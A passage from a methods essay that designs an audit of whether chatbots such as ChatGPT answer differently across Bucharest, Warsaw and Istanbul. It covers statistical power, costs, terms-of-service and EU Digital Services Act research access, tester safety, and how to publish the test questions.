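- the full text, its language and how long it took to arrive

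Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the twelve-location study, Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderated answers typically arrived in 3.3 seconds and others in 6.0. They suggest that filters act early. But the moderated answers were less than half as long (a median of 419 characters, compared with 941), and shorter answers take less time to generate.

The five runs fall on different days, so the variation between them mixes chance with changes in the news or the product. To measure chance alone, in a tenth of the rounds the auditor sends every query from two accounts in the same country at the same moment. This adds 2,160 answers. The auditor can also use the duplicates for a sham comparison between two groups of accounts in Bucharest. If those groups differ by more than chance would explain, the accounts may also be causing some of the apparent differences between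 countries.

Every day, in separate conversations, the auditor also asks each chatbot which country the user is in and what the local news is. Ten of these checks a day for each chatbot and country add 600 answers. The auditor sets the criteria for passing in the plan beforehand and draws no conclusion about location from a chatbot that fails.

### Rating without knowing the country

An automated judge then receives the questions and answers in random order, without the country, the account or the name of the chatbot. Some answers reveal the country, for example with the phrase "here in Poland". The auditor can mask such phrases in the judge's copy and keep the original for the other measures.

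Two native speakers of each language label about 200 answers, drawn evenly from the countries and chatbots, under the same conditions. The auditor uses these labels to correct for the judge's mistakes in each language. The analyst can work with countries labelled A to D until the main results are final, to avoid being tempted to adjust the method if a country such as Turkey looks less unusual than expected.

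### What the audit could detect

With the illustrative variances from the earlier examples, the standard error of the difference between two countries is 0.027 within one language and one chatbot. An estimated difference of 1.96 standard errors would be statistically significant. But if the true difference were exactly that size, about half of all audits would miss it, because chance would push their estimates below the threshold. An audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference (80 per cent power) if that difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 8 percentage points.

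| Comparison between two countries | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One language, one chatbot, all 120 questions | 0.027 | 8 points |
| The same, with a stricter threshold to allow for 54 comparisons | 0.027 | 11 points |
| The same, with only the 40 contested questions | 0.047 | 13 points |
| One chatbot, average of three languages | 0.016 to 0.022 | 4 to 6 points |

The last row gives a range because the gain depends on the questions. If a question draws extra refusals in Turkey in all three languages, the auditor learns less by asking it in more languages.

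If the measured difference were zero, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −5 to +5 points, so the auditor could rule out a 10-point difference but not a 3-point one.

All these figures are calculated from invented variances, so the auditor should first run a pilot with perhaps 20 questions to estimate the real ones. If the effect of location varied twice as much between questions as assumed (a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.02), the 8 points in the first row would become 9.

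### What it would cost

Lipphardt and colleagues spent 5,104 euros collecting and labelling more than 700,000 answers. Of that, 3,484 euros went on running their own servers, which this audit doesn't need. They spent 1,000 euros on API fees for collecting answers and 520 on fees for labelling them. At the same rate, the API fees for 21,600 answers would be about 50 euros. They also spent 100 euros on VPNs, a cost that wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of answers.

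Those fees paid for answers from cheap models without web search. If a current model with search cost 10 cents an answer, the total would be 2,160 euros. Even then, people's time would probably cost more. At two minutes per label, the 600 human-labelled answers would take two raters 20 hours each. Writing and translating the questions would take additional time.

Collecting the answers by hand in the apps would take far longer. At two minutes each, 21,600 answers would take 720 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person. Five testers in each of the four countries could finish in 36 hours each, if they all followed one timetable. Testers wouldn't need to know Polish to paste in the Polish questions.

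| Route | Answers | Cost of collection | Detectable difference | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIs | 21,600 | Tens to thousands of euros | 8 points | The app's hidden instructions, filters and memory |
| Apps, by hand | 21,600 | 720 hours | 8 points | Most of the technical record, such as search queries |
| Apps, by hand, reduced | 1,440 | 48 hours | 10 points | Two countries, two languages and three of the five runs |

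The reduced version includes all 120 questions, each asked twice in both countries, so it loses little precision. A sensible compromise is to run the full design through APIs and the reduced one in the apps. If answers differ between Bucharest and Istanbul in the apps but not through the APIs, the cause may be a part of the product that the APIs bypass.

### Terms of service and blocked browsers

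A program that operates the apps would combine their realism with the low cost of APIs, but the companies generally forbid it. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use barred users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically" and from bypassing protective measures. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allowed bots and scripts only through an API key or with the company's permission.

It is less clear whether such terms also prohibit faking a location. An auditor who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT from a country that OpenAI doesn't serve is bypassing a restriction. But OpenAI serves both Romania and Poland, so an auditor in Bucharest who uses a VPN to appear in Warsaw doesn't gain access to anything new.

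Technical blocks may prevent an audit before the question of permission arises. In their comparison of APIs and web interfaces, Lipphardt and colleagues tried Selenium, a common tool for controlling a browser with code. The chatbots blocked the queries, and the stated reason was protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic. The audit described here would send each chatbot two queries a minute, too few to flood a site, but an automatic defence can't detect a script's purpose. Stanusch and colleagues did automate Copilot in 2024 with purpose-built software, but they warn that such software is expensive to build and that research access to chatbots through official APIs is rare.

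Researchers who go ahead without permission take a legal risk of uncertain size. Verfassungsblog (2025) lists possible claims under terms of service, copyright and data protection law. It reports that the social network X disputed researchers' rights to data in Germany and sued researchers in Ireland over their reporting. Legal uncertainty alone often stops universities from approving a project. The UK government's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* reports that in Britain, too, scraping has become legally riskier, while companies have withdrawn APIs and other research tools.

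Some companies give researchers permission to scrape. Democracy Reporting International (2025) points out that YouTube allows it for those who join Google's research programme, which holds them accountable while keeping the data accessible. A similar scheme for chatbots could let approved researchers automate a fixed number of queries from declared accounts. But a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors could treat them differently, so auditors would still need some runs from undeclared accounts for comparison.

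### What EU law gives researchers

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) can override some of these terms. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet rely on the new duties.

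It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page counts only users of ChatGPT's search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put that number at 159.1 million and note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", since it can also answer without searching. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests, for example, that a request to name the candidates in a local election should now come under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

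OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that this could include the chat function. Until someone settles whether it does, an auditor has a legal reason as well as a scientific one to record whether each answer involved a search.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access. One, under its twelfth paragraph, covers data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need a university post. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, use it only for research on systemic risks in the EU, and show that their request is necessary and proportionate. Calculating how many answers the audit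 needs would help with the last condition.

The Commission has already enforced this paragraph of the DSA against a ban on scraping. On 5 December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for several breaches of the DSA. As Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, one breach was that X's terms prohibited researchers from independently collecting public information. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under article 40* adds that the decision rejected access fees, at least where a company offers no free alternative.

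The decision suggests that OpenAI couldn't simply point to its own ban on automation once its duties begin. But unlike a post on X, a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the researcher asks for it. In a December article, Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that "publicly accessible" should mean any information that the public can access. Anyone can get an answer from ChatGPT, so that reading might cover the audit. A company could reply that a right to data doesn't include a right to make its computers produce 21,600 new answers. Search results pages raise the same difficulty, because search engines also assemble them on request, yet the DSA plainly applies to search engines.

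The other kind of access, under the fourth paragraph, covers data that no outside audit can collect. A researcher applies to a national regulator for "vetted" status and requests specific internal data. For this audit, the most useful data would be the location text in ChatGPT's hidden instructions, any filters that apply only in certain countries, the dates of updates, and which accounts were in which A/B tests. With these, the auditor could explain differences between answers as well as detect them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

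Under both routes, researchers may live anywhere but must study risks in the European Union, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. The comparison of Bucharest with Warsaw qualifies, particularly for questions about elections. Answers collected in Istanbul qualify only if the auditor can argue that they help explain a risk inside the EU, for instance as a point of comparison.

The rights also differ between chatbots. The August announcement didn't include Gemini or Claude. Stanusch and colleagues, writing before it, thought that the DSA covered Copilot as part of the search engine Bing, which the Commission had designated in 2023. They were less certain about Gemini because it runs at its own address, separate from Google's search page. An auditor of three chatbots might therefore have a right to collect answers from one, an arguable right to collect them from another, and no right to collect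 them from the third.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it gives researchers no right to test a model on their own initiative. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use Article 92 to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the models through APIs. An outside auditor could become one of those experts. But the power concerns a model's compliance and its systemic risks, and a comparison of the ChatGPT app's answers in two cities may fall outside both. Stanusch and colleagues add that the Act presumes a model inside a service designated under the DSA to meet the corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This presumption may now apply to the models in ChatGPT.

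### Protecting testers

Local testers raise the fewest legal doubts about terms of service, because they are real people typing questions from their actual locations, but they also face the greatest personal risk. The Oversight Board selected Turkey as one of the countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. A tester in Istanbul who asks for arguments against the president leaves that request in an account, on a phone and in a company's records. It would be hard to prove afterwards that the request came from a researcher's list.

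To protect testers in Turkey from prosecution, the auditor can divide the work. The testers ask only harmless questions, such as those that check the location, and the auditor confirms that a VPN server in Turkey produces the same kinds of answers. The auditor then sends the sensitive questions through that server from abroad, with accounts that belong to nobody in the country. A VPN that works for harmless questions may not work for sensitive ones, because a filter could treat them differently, but protecting the testers justifies that uncertainty.

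Residential proxies would be a bad choice for the same questions, because the chatbot company's records would link the request to a household that may know nothing about the audit.

Raters need some protection too. Lipphardt and colleagues obtained ethics board approval because the native speakers who checked their translations had to read hateful and disturbing statements, and they told the checkers what to expect. They also limited the rate of their queries and, where possible, opted out of having their prompts used for training. Opting out keeps harmful text out of future models and protects later audits, since a model trained on the test questions may answer them differently from questions it has not seen.

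### Publishing the questions

Publishing the questions creates the same problem. It lets others check the audit, but a company could use the list to correct its answers to only those questions. An auditor who plans to repeat the test could publish 90 of the 120 questions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the other 30. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the hidden questions, but anyone can use it later to verify that the auditor didn't change them. With 30 questions, the auditor can detect only differences of about 15 points or more, which is enough to expose a large improvement confined to the published list.

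Some material should stay private for longer. A question about making a bomb reveals little, but a chatbot's full answer might help someone build one, so the auditor can publish the answer's label and share its text only with researchers who apply for it. Records of individual runs also need editing, because a time, an IP address and a city could together identify a tester. The auditor should publish questions about obscure false claims only after the last run, since a chatbot that searches the web might otherwise find the audit's own page and answer from it.
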